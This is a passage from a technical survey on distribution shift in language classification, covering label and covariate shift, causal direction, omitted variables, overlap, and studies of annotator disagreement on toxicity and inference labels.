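The first row shows label shift, where the iterative method does very well. The confusion-matrix method does worse, partly because some of the training sets had only 2% of their reviews in one class, too few to estimate the error rates reliably. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the estimated difference between the two rates was below 0.05.

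In the second and third rows, the share of positive examples stays the same and only the product category changes. Both corrections now make the results worse, and the iterative method goes from best to worst. Because that method assumes label shift, it treats any change in the scores as a change in class proportions. González and colleagues treat these rows as covariate shift, since they use the same star threshold for both categories. They did not check whether the same text would earn the same rating in each category, so the labelling rule may have changed a little too.

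The last two rows combine both changes. The iterative method is still the best of the four when the product mix changes only partly, but no method is usable when the category changes completely.

In another experiment, González and colleagues varied the number of positive reviews in one category and kept everything else the same. This changed what a typical positive review looked like, and the corrections became less accurate. Simple counting improved, but only because two of its errors partly cancelled out. When the researchers used different star thresholds for training and testing, which changes the labelling rule, every method got worse as the gap between the thresholds grew.

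A developer may not be able to tell from unlabelled texts alone which kind of shift has occurred, so they have to justify their choice of correction partly with knowledge of how the texts and labels were produced.

### Whether the text or the label comes first

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tied the choice between the two factorisations to the direction of causation. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues had used this idea to predict which learning methods should work. A task is causal if the model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a first-person account of this work, reports that many classifiers turned out to be solving anticausal problems.

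The argument rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect do not influence or carry information about each other. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give the example of one person asking a question and another answering it. Either could be replaced without affecting the other, although this may not hold in a classroom, where a teacher adapts the question to the pupil.

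If an annotator reads a finished text and labels it, the text causes the label. The distribution of texts, p(x), can change while the annotator's rule, p(y|x), stays the same, so covariate shift is plausible. If a writer already holds an opinion and expresses it in a text, the label causes the text. The share of writers with each opinion, p(y), can then change while the way they express it, p(x|y), stays the same, so label shift is plausible. In this second case, p(x) and p(y|x) will usually change together. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) therefore holds that we should expect p(y|x) to stay the same only when the input causes the label.

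But the principle implies only that one part can change without the other, so both may still change. If an employer gives annotators new guidelines and writers adopt new slang, neither assumption holds, even if the direction of causation is clear.

A person can also create label shift by selecting texts by label, as the developer of the toxicity filter did. It doesn't matter whether the text or the label came first, because random selection within each class leaves p(x|y) unchanged.

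### Sorting text tasks by causal direction

Jin and colleagues applied the distinction to common language-processing tasks. They classified each task mainly by which variable came first, provided the second was produced from it.

| Type | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Summarisation, parsing, tagging, information extraction, generating text from data | A person produces the output after seeing the input |
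| Anticausal | Identifying attributes of an author, classifying the sentiment of reviews | The attribute or opinion exists before the text |
| Mixed, or dependent on how people collected the data | Translation, question answering, question generation, intent classification, text style transfer | The order differs between datasets, or is unclear |

The same task can be causal or anticausal, depending on how its data was collected. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators wrote questions for passages that already contained the answers, so predicting the answer is anticausal. For Natural Questions, annotators looked for answers to questions that people had already typed into a search engine, so predicting the answer is causal. Intent classification is anticausal if writers state their own intent before writing, and causal if other people infer it from the text. Developers often merge datasets of both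 kinds, and Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction for each input-output pair.

### Evidence that the direction matters

Jin and colleagues first tested the underlying principle by compressing translated text. If the original text and the translation process are independent, describing the original and then the translation should take less space than describing them in the reverse order. They used neural networks to measure the description length on six datasets in which they could identify the original language.

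The causal order was shorter in five of the six. For English texts translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order. The exception was French translated into English, where the causal order took 759 kilobits and the reverse took 703. Between English and French, the order starting with English was shorter whichever language the text was originally written in, so a property of the languages or of the models may have outweighed the causal direction. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small size of the dataset or shared grammar and meaning may explain the exception. They had no satisfactory way to test the differences for statistical significance.

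They then considered semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. In a causal task, a model can learn p(x) from the unlabelled texts, but by the principle p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so these texts should not help. They may help in an anticausal task, for example if happy and unhappy customers write in such different ways that their reviews form two clusters, which a model can find without labels.

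To control the causal direction, Jin and colleagues encrypted English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and added random noise to the side they chose as the effect. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. Semi-supervised training added 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and 38 in the anticausal direction.

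The size of that gap is probably an artefact of the design. The extra training consisted of restoring corrupted text, and the task in the anticausal direction was to recover clean text from a noisy version. The training was therefore direct practice for the anticausal direction and much less useful for the other.

Their review of published results is closer to ordinary practice. It also covers domain adaptation, which here means further training on a small labelled sample from the target domain.

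| Method | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 points (55 results, standard deviation 4.23) | 1.70 points (50 results, standard deviation 2.05) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results, standard deviation 6.57) | 1.26 points (11 results, standard deviation 1.79) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the spread within each group is large. Jin and colleagues note that selection bias and unequal research effort across tasks could have exaggerated the differences. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, parsing and tagging require a structured output, while sentiment classification requires a single label.

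The domain adaptation result is hard to interpret as evidence that the labelling rule, p(y|x), is stable. Jin and colleagues expect adaptation to work better in causal tasks because p(y|x) stays the same. But if it did, a flexible model trained on enough source data would often need little help from target labels. A large gain from those labels could equally mean that the rule had changed and the model had to learn the new one. Neither comparison measured whether p(y|x) or p(x|y) stayed the same, so the case for matching the assumption to the causal direction still rests mostly on the theoretical argument.

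### Sentiment, where both directions occur

Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anticausal because a customer's opinion leads to the review. But most review datasets use the star rating as the label, not the opinion itself. The customer's experience may produce both the rating and the text, in which case neither causes the other.

Label shift can hold exactly for customers' opinions but only approximately for their ratings, if the ratings are noisy. Suppose 90% of satisfied and 10% of dissatisfied customers give a high rating, and each group always writes in its own way. If half of all customers are satisfied, 90% of the highly rated reviews come from satisfied customers. If only 10% are satisfied, the figure is 50%, so the typical text of a highly rated review changes even though the customers in each group behave as before. The noisier the ratings, the worse the approximation.

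Some customers may also decide on the rating only after weighing up their experience in writing. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these reviews from those in which a quick overall reaction came first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. They inferred that the review had led to the rating if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and that the rating had come first if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. They based this test on the peak-end rule from psychology, which describes how people remember an experience.

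| Reviews of at least five sentences | Number | Review came first | Rating came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34,851 | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 2,582 | 54% | 46% |
| Apps | 9,696 | 39% | 61% |

These shares are weak evidence. Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers what they had done, and two formulas unrelated to the order of events might also split the reviews roughly in half. Individual results can depend on a single sentence. In one of their examples, a four-star review of a bar ends by advising readers to order two dipping sauces because one is not enough. The sentence is praise, but it received a score of only 1.60. The average of all the sentences was therefore 0.09 from the star rating and the peak-end figure 0.87 away, which put the review firmly in the first group. If that sentence had scored 4.5, the distances would have been nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.59.

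The causal direction is clearer when someone other than the author labels the text. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, counts a task as causal if the input was collected before people annotated the output. By this criterion, sentiment classification is causal if annotators label finished reviews, even though each reviewer had an opinion before writing.

The same event can therefore cause different shifts in two datasets of the same reviews. Suppose a phone gets worse after a redesign and more of its buyers are unhappy. A bland review such as "It makes calls" now comes from an unhappy buyer more often than before. If the labels are the buyers' own opinions, the review is less likely to be positive, and correcting for the change in class proportions is appropriate. If the labels come from annotators who see only the text, the review is as likely to be labeled positive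 as before, because they judge it the same way, and the correction would introduce an error.

The toxicity filter has the same ambiguity. Correcting a comment's score from 0.9 to 0.32 was right because the developer had changed the class proportions by selecting comments by label. If the toxic share had fallen because people on the site had become more polite, a comment that nine out of ten annotators used to call toxic would still look toxic to nine out of ten, so its score should stay at 0.9.

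## Changes in the labelling rule, and information missing from the text

In both versions of the toxicity example, annotators kept to one standard. Suppose instead that the site rewrites its guidelines so that mild insults count as toxic rather than harmless. People post the same comments as before, but some now need a different label. A filter that had learned the old guidelines perfectly would mislabel every mild insult.

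### What a changed rule costs

Suppose the source and target rules each give every text one definite label and disagree on a share d of the target texts. A model that always follows the source rule is right where the rules agree and wrong where they disagree, so its target accuracy is 1 − d. If the rules disagree only on mild insults, which make up 20% of the target comments, a filter that follows the source rule perfectly scores 80%, and the other 20 points are errors expected from the change in rule.

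The share d refers to the target texts. Two rules might disagree on 1% of the source texts, where mild insults are rare, and on 20% of the target texts. Measuring d directly requires two sets of labels for the same target texts, one under each rule.

A model that departs from the source rule can score above or below 1 − d. Let e be the share of target texts on which it departs from the source rule, and m the share on which it departs and the two rules also disagree. With two classes, a departure is a mistake where the rules agree and a lucky hit where they disagree, which gives

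target accuracy = 1 − d − e + 2m.

Suppose two filters each depart from the old guidelines on 10% of comments. If the first departs only on comments where the old and new guidelines agree, it scores 70% under the new guidelines. If the second departs by flagging half of the mild insults, which the old guidelines allowed, it scores 90%, higher than a filter that follows the old guidelines perfectly. After a conditional shift, a model that learned the source rule less well can therefore get a higher target score.

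The disagreement term in Zhao and colleagues' limit on target error is related to d. In Chen and Xia's restatement, the term is the average disagreement over the source texts or over the target texts, whichever is smaller. A developer can use the limit to see how high the target error could get, but not to work out what a perfect learner of the source rule would score.

When labels are probabilistic, a changed rule can lower accuracy in two ways. Let a(x) be the most probable label for text x in the source. A model that always gives this label has a target accuracy of

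Σ p_T(x) p_T(a(x)|x),

while the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on the same texts is

Σ p_T(x) max_y p_T(y|x).

The difference between the two sums is how much worse the model does because it learned the source rule. The table shows the calculation for a single text with two possible labels.

| Readers who call the text positive, source | Same, target | Accuracy of best source answer, source | Same answer, target | Best attainable, target | Cost of the old rule |
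|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

In the top row, accuracy falls by 30 points because readers agree less, but the majority label is unchanged, so no other answer would have done better. Keeping the old rule lowers accuracy below the best achievable only where the majority label changes. A model that reports probabilities will still be overconfident in the top row, because it will assign 90% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

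Hupkes and colleagues argue that when the same example has contradictory labels in the training and test data, it is unclear which decision counts as good generalisation. The filter could apply the guidelines it was trained on or give the label that the new guidelines require, and nothing in the comments or the old labels favours the second option. They say that researchers in language processing therefore often treat such a shift as an obstacle to remove rather than a setting for testing models.

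Even a robust model cannot be ready for every change of standards, because the guidelines could just as well have become more lenient, and no single answer suits both changes. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, describe the same difficulty in a more formal setting. Suppose we want a model that does well even if the target is the least favourable part of its training data. If that part can be any set of examples, the worst case is the set the model gets wrong. The covariate shift assumption avoids this problem, because the best classifier for the source is then also the best for any such target. However, Srivastava and colleagues say that the assumption is "usually violated", and they identify a mechanism, though they do not count cases.

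### How an omitted variable changes the rule

Let z be something that affects the label but is not in the text, such as the type of product under review. The labelling rule for the text alone is then an average over the possible values of z:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z).

Suppose that readers who know both the text x and the product z judge as before, so p(y|x, z) stays the same. The labelling rule for the text alone, p(y|x), can still change, because it is an average of p(y|x, z) weighted by p(z|x), the share of each product among reviews with that text.

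Consider Hupkes and colleagues' sentence "it doesn't run", and suppose that it is negative in 95% of software reviews that consist of it and in 5% of such mascara reviews. In the source, 90% of the reviews with this text are about software. The negative share is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%.

In the target, only 10% are about software:

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%.

The best answer in the source is "negative", which is right 86% of the time there and 14% of the time in the target. A classifier given the product type could be right 95% of the time in both.

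The 86% error rate in the target therefore has three parts. Five points would remain even if the classifier knew the product. Another nine come from not knowing the product, because the best prediction from the text alone in the target is "positive", which is right 86% of the time, compared with 95% when the product is known. The remaining 72 points come from the change in the product mix.

The nine points of error were already present in the source data, where a developer could easily have mistaken them for disagreement between readers. Whether error is irreducible depends on what the classifier receives as input, so labels that look random given the text alone may be quite predictable when its context is included.

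A change in the mix of products matters for a review only if the text leaves the product uncertain and the label depends on the product. The first condition follows from Bayes' rule, by which p(z|x) is proportional to p(z) p(x|z). The table compares "it doesn't run" with two reviews that each meet only one of these conditions.

| Review | Software share, source → target | Negative if about software | Negative if about mascara | Negative overall, source → target |
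|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't run" | 90% → 10% | 95% | 5% | 86% → 14% |
| "The app crashes" | 100% → 100% | 99% | Does not occur | 99% → 99% |
| "I love it" | 90% → 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% → 2% |

If 5% of the target reviews are like the one in the top row and the rest are like those below it, the change in the rule lowers overall accuracy by 3.6 points (5% × 72). Short texts are probably affected more than long ones, because a long review usually makes clear what it is about.

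Neither standard correction helps here. Weighting the training data by density ratios gives every copy of "it doesn't run" the same weight, so 86% of the weighted copies are still negative. If half the reviews of each product are negative, the overall negative share stays at 50% whatever the mix of products, so a correction for class proportions changes nothing.

### Authors, readers, dates and lost information

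Product type is easy to obtain because a shop knows what each review is about, but other omitted variables are harder. Michel gives the example of slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. Whether a comment containing such a word is toxic can depend on who wrote it, and even human annotators may struggle to judge it without knowing that. If a classifier is trained on a general discussion site and then used on a forum for one of these communities, the mix of speakers changes, and so does the probability that a given text is toxic.

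The omitted variable can also be the person who supplies the label. Michel notes that professional translators may follow slightly different conventions, perhaps because they trained in different places, so the same sentence gets different reference translations. He cites Widmer and Kubat, who in 1996 attributed such changes to an "unknown context". The omitted variable can also be the date, since the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on when someone asks. Hupkes and colleagues extend the idea to the task itself. The same sentence might be labelled negative in a sentiment task and positive, meaning toxic, in a toxicity task.

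Information can also go missing inside the model. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes variables outside the text from details that the text contains but the model's representation loses. The earlier classifier that could not tell "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" had lost such details. When the mix of these two phrases changed, the change was a covariate shift for a reader of the full text but a conditional shift for the classifier. Here the failure does count against the classifier's design, because the missing information was in the text.

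Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical model that predicts heart disease from obesity. Obesity is a useful sign in the general population, but it is misleading at a rehabilitation centre with many former smokers, because smokers are often underweight and still have a high risk of heart disease. Smoking is the omitted variable. If smoking is the only variable whose distribution changes, the risk given obesity alone changes even though the risk given both obesity and smoking stays the same.

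A hidden variable that directly affects both the text and the label can change p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) at once. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this case with a hidden variable that directly affects only one of them, the cause of the other. That produces covariate shift if the text causes the label, and label shift if the label causes the text. When the variable affects both, only the joint distribution of text and label for each value of that variable stays the same, and nobody can observe this without knowing the variable.

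Product type affects both what customers write and how readers interpret it. Reddy and colleagues consider this the usual case. Their evidence comes from simulations and tabular data rather than text, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in language tasks.

In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the hidden variable differs between environments. Three methods designed for out-of-distribution generalisation gave much the same result. A model can therefore fit its source data well and still learn a relation that is wrong in every environment.

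### Putting the context into the input

Defenders of the covariate-shift assumption can accept all of this and still argue that x was poorly chosen. If x consists of the review and the product type, "it doesn't run" is negative 95% of the time for software and 5% of the time for mascara, in both source and target. Only the proportions of the inputs have changed, which is covariate shift by definition.

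Hupkes and colleagues describe two common ways to deal with a changed rule. One is to add a marker for the domain or task to the input, so that one model can keep both rules and choose between them. An instruction in a prompt can serve the same purpose. Hupkes and colleagues add that if the markers for both domains or tasks occur in both training and test data, there may be no shift left. The other way is to train the model further on examples from the target. This teaches it the new rule, but a later test no longer measures what it learned from the source alone.

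According to Srivastava and colleagues, there is enough context when, once we know the text and the context, learning whether an example came from the source or the target tells us nothing more about its label. This makes the defence very flexible, because someone can always name more context until the condition holds. But the source must also contain examples of the resulting combinations of text and context.

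Suppose all of the source reviews are about software and all of the target reviews are about mascara. If the input is the text alone, source and target overlap on the sentence "it doesn't run", but its label changes from negative to positive. If the input also includes the product type, the labelling rule stays the same, but "it doesn't run" never occurs with mascara in the source. The same failure therefore violates the assumption of a fixed rule under the first description and the assumption of overlap under the second. In either case, the model could not have learned the right answer from the source data.

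At the extreme, the context could be the name of the dataset. Source and target would then share no inputs, so no input could have a different label in each. The labelling rule would count as fixed whatever the annotators did, so the covariate-shift assumption would hold trivially.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, make a similar point about finite samples. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and test samples. If none does, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. For long texts, the assumption is therefore hard to refute by comparing labels, and equally hard to confirm.

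They also give an example in which the assumption holds and learning still fails. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains every second point, all with label 0, and the target contains the points in between, all with label 1. No point has two labels, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. The two sets are close together, and a simple cut-off on the line could label either set perfectly. But a cut-off that labels every source point correctly gets at most one target point right.

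The source and target in this example do not overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing point a very small probability would make them overlap without changing the result. Overlap is therefore not enough if it only means a non-zero probability. Their theorems show that a fixed labelling rule alone guarantees nothing about the target, though they concern the worst case, and natural language is more regular than a line of alternating labels.

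### The trade-off between a fixed rule and overlap

Causal inference studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not face this same trade-off. Researchers adjust for covariates such as age and income, and usually need two assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same covariates, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Overlap requires that people with any given covariates could have ended up in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that adding covariates makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, because a detailed enough description of a person predicts almost perfectly whether they received the treatment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point.

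The argument can be applied to text by treating the source and target as the two treatment groups, and the text and its context as the covariates. Unconfoundedness then corresponds to a fixed labelling rule. This is an inference, since D'Amour and colleagues do not discuss language. In machine learning, *Unsupervised domain adaptation by learning using privileged information* (2023) makes a related point. It pairs covariate shift with overlap and notes that high-dimensional inputs such as images often violate overlap, partly because they contain irrelevant details.

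Dividing reviews by more attributes quickly reduces the number of examples in each group. Suppose a developer has 10,000 source reviews from two product categories. Dividing them further by ten possible years, twenty countries and five age groups for the reviewer makes 2,000 combinations, with an average of five reviews in each. Few of those five will contain the sentence the developer cares about.

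The mathematics of overlap suggests that long texts have the same problem even without added context. In a pool with equal numbers of source and target texts, let g(x) be the probability that text x came from the target. Strict overlap requires g(x) to lie between η and 1 − η for every text, where η is a fixed number above zero. The target-to-source density ratio is g(x)/(1 − g(x)), so with η = 0.1, no text can be more than nine times as probable in one distribution as in the other.

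D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can tell the two groups apart with more than 1 − η accuracy. A developer can therefore test for overlap by training a program to tell source texts from target texts. If it is right 99% of the time, at least some texts are 99 or more times as probable in one group as in the other. A program could probably tell software reviews from mascara reviews with very high accuracy, given a few sentences of each.

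They also limit the total information that distinguishes the groups, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With equal groups, it cannot exceed

(1 − 2η) × log((1 − η)/η),

however many covariates there are. For η = 0.1 the limit is about 2.5 bits. If we treat the words of a review as its covariates, a 100-word review can contain on average only 0.025 bits per word about which distribution it came from. Longer texts would need to be still more alike, word for word, which two real domains are unlikely to be.

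Strict overlap is a demanding condition, and D'Amour and colleagues describe weaker alternatives. If the groups differ only in some summary of the covariates, overlap in that summary is enough. A developer could also make assumptions about the labelling rule, for example that "I love it" is praise whatever the product. Such assumptions let a model apply what it learned about one product to another, but the developer must justify them from knowledge of the language, because they cannot be tested on source data for products that never occur there.

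The practical aim is therefore to add the context that affects the label and leave out the rest. In the mascara example, that means including the product category but not the reviewer's account number, which would make almost every input unique. When the important variable is unavailable, a substitute may help. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs was enough to recover the correct direction of the relation, and adding a variable informative about the hidden one improved predictions further. For reviews, a similar substitute might be the other reviews on the same page, where words such as "lashes" would reveal the product.

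More context can also make a stable rule unstable. Suppose readers of a shop's website can mark reviews as helpful and tend to mark negative ones, so a classifier could use the number of votes as evidence about the label. If the shop redesigns its pages and readers start to vote mostly for positive reviews, the rule for text and votes changes, although the rule for text alone does not. D'Amour and colleagues mention known exceptions to the advice that more covariates are better.

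Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid needing context at test time. They ask crowd workers to suggest further reasons why each training example's features might have led to its label. They then train a model that sees only the original features to do well across different mixes of those reasons. This improved results by 5 to 10% on rotated digit recognition and by 1.5 to 5% on data about New York police stops.

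The method protects against a bad mix of products but cannot tell the classifier which product a text is about. If the software share for "it doesn't run" could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the safest strategy for a classifier that sees only the text is to guess at random, which guarantees 50% accuracy. Always answering "negative" could lower accuracy to 14%. A classifier given the product as well would reach 95%.

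The meaning of a 14% score on this sentence therefore depends on what input the model received. If it received only the text, a perfect learner of the source rule would also have scored 14%. If every review came with its product category and the source included plenty of mascara reviews with this wording, the model could have scored 95%, and the 81-point gap reflects a failure of the model.

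## Evidence from datasets labelled by different people, for different purposes and at different times

The software and mascara reviews are invented examples of how a labelling rule can change. To find out whether real rules change, researchers can give the same text to different people, under different instructions or at different times, and compare the labels. This comparison gives direct evidence, whereas a model's drop in performance on a new dataset is only indirect evidence, because new vocabulary, different class proportions or a shortcut learned from the source data could also cause the drop.

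Direct evidence still needs a baseline, because divided readers will give different labels by chance. Suppose a share p of one group of annotators and a share q of another would call a text toxic. Two annotators from different groups disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two from the same group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the group. Disagreement between the groups exceeds the average disagreement within them by

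p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

If 90% of one group of annotators and 60% of another call a text toxic, two annotators from different groups disagree 42% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for two from the same group. The 30-point difference between the groups' labelling rules adds only nine points of disagreement. Two datasets can therefore disagree about many texts even if their rules are the same, and a real difference between their rules can be hard to see in the raw disagreement rates.

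### Toxicity ratings and the people who give them

The clearest direct evidence about annotators comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 social-media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English and contained neither. Participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including one on racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table gives the correlations between participants' beliefs and their ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

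| Characteristic of the rater | Correlation with "offensive" rating | Correlation with "racist" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist-beliefs questionnaire account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found these posts. Everyone rated the same texts, so differences between texts cannot explain the correlation. If a developer recruits annotators for the source and target data from populations with different beliefs, the labelling rule for such posts will change.

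Some differences between groups were small. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. Replacing every white rater with a Black one would raise the average by about a quarter of a point, which would change few majority labels on posts that both groups find clearly offensive.

More conservative raters gave lower toxicity ratings to anti-Black posts but higher ones to posts in African American English and to swearing. A developer therefore could not correct for a change of annotators by raising or lowering the filter's threshold, because different kinds of post would need opposite corrections.

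Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow sample, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study with 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 raters. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Political leaning was clearly associated with these ratings in the first study but is not among the significant results for these posts in the second.

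Both studies asked annotators for their own opinions and gave them no definition of toxicity. Annotators with detailed guidelines might differ less, although Sap and colleagues cite earlier work that found large disagreement even with a definition. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) had annotators relabel three datasets, using the United Nations definition of hate speech for one of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.71 for sentiment about a topic, 0.68 for stance and only 0.52 for hate speech, even with that definition. These figures compare the new annotators with one another, so they measure disagreement among readers rather than changes in the labelling rule between datasets.

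Some conflicting labels may be mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a review of HateXplain, a dataset with the classes hate speech, offensive and normal. A model disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 test labels, and two researchers with a background in hate speech detection found 335 of those cases problematic. Some posts labelled normal, for example, contained derogatory language about a group. The 335 cases make up 17% of the test set, but the researchers reviewed only texts where the model and the label disagreed, which are the most likely to have bad labels. The figure also covers errors within only one dataset, so a developer who finds that HateXplain conflicts with another dataset would have to separate such errors from differences in the labelling rules.

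### Disagreement about what follows from a sentence

People disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, as they do about toxicity, even though inference seems more like a matter of logic. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected new judgements on sentence pairs from five inference datasets, including MNLI. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), raters used a scale to judge how strongly the first sentence implied the second, whereas the original datasets had used discrete labels.

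Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement very often persisted as they collected more ratings, so they could not dismiss it as noise. It also persisted when they varied how much context the raters saw. If the omitted variable were mainly the surrounding text, showing raters more of it should have increased their agreement. In the pairs where it did not, the omitted variable may be who the rater is.

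This disagreement does not by itself violate the covariate-shift assumption. If 60% of readers accept an inference in both the source and the target, the rule has not changed. The rule changes if the readers who label the two datasets differ in how much they take for granted, or if their instructions differ on how to label the same uncertainty. Suppose most readers think a conclusion is 90% likely. They would label the pair neutral if "entailment" is defined as what must be true, but entailment if the definition includes what is very probably true. A model trained on one set of labels would then fail on the other, even though readers interpret the sentences the same way in both.

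Researchers also collect the labels in different ways. MNLI's crowd workers received a sentence and wrote a second one that the first had to entail, contradict or leave open, so the label began as the writer's intention. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters judged finished pairs, and some readers may not see a contradiction that the writer intended.

Persistent disagreement can also come from a task that people find hard. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* concerns sentences such as "She began the book", which do not state what she began to do. The researchers attribute the disagreement they found to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and they think only one label is typically correct. A model that learned the crowd's labels for such sentences perfectly would also learn the crowd's mistakes.

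### Models that meet new writers

In many datasets, crowd workers write the texts as well as the labels. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how well models perform on examples from workers whose writing was not in the training data. They trained BERT on MNLI and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment, they included the writer's identity in the input for each example. In another, they held out all the examples by five less productive workers and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They repeated this comparison for five groups of workers.

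| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Workers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on new writers, range over five groups | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent drop. Each held-out group of writers wrote about 44 to 131 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but all five drops are large. For CommonsenseQA, four of the five changes are smaller than their standard deviation over repeated runs, and the gain from giving the model the writer's identity was not statistically significant.

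Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers write harder questions. They held out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training set. If the examples were inherently hard, accuracy should have changed little. It rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly at all on MNLI.

The experiment makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for those two datasets, but it does not show that the labelling rule changed. A model can use a writer's habits, such as a typical way of phrasing wrong options, as a shortcut. The shortcut stops working when the writer changes, even if every reader would still choose the same answer to a science question. A few labelled examples from the new writer would help the model whether the labelling rule had changed or only the writer's habits had. The result is therefore compatible with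 covariate shift, and on OpenBookQA the failure may well count against the model.

The same reasoning applies to the writer's identity. If a question already determines its answer, a model that interprets every question correctly gains nothing from being told who wrote it. BERT's performance did improve when it was given the writer's identity, which may mean only that it had not learned to interpret the questions well enough.

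### Different definitions of abuse

Annotators' labels may also differ because researchers ask them different questions. Abuse detection datasets, for example, use several overlapping categories. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats offensive language as a broad category that includes rudeness and swearing, abusive language as also involving intent, and hate speech as falling within both. Cyberbullying is repeated over time, so a single message may not contain enough information to identify it.

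The choice of which categories count as positive can greatly affect the labels in a dataset, as in the roughly 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2017. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that crowd workers labelled 77% of these tweets as offensive and 6% as hateful, which leaves 17% that are neither. If one developer counts only hateful tweets as positive and another counts both hateful and offensive ones, they will disagree on 77% of the tweets. A filter that had learned the broader rule perfectly would be 23% accurate under the narrower one, and only 7% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. All of its errors would be expected failures, because they come from the difference between the two rules.

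That 77% is not typical of everyday language. Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon, as *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes, so offensive words were bound to be common. The two rules would disagree far less often in a random sample of tweets.

Hate speech also does not always contain offensive language. *THOS* (2023) labelled one set of tweets for both hate and offence, and about 55% of the hateful tweets contained no offensive language. A perfect detector of offensive language would miss more than half of these hateful tweets. This is direct evidence that the two categories are not interchangeable, because both labels were applied to the same tweets.

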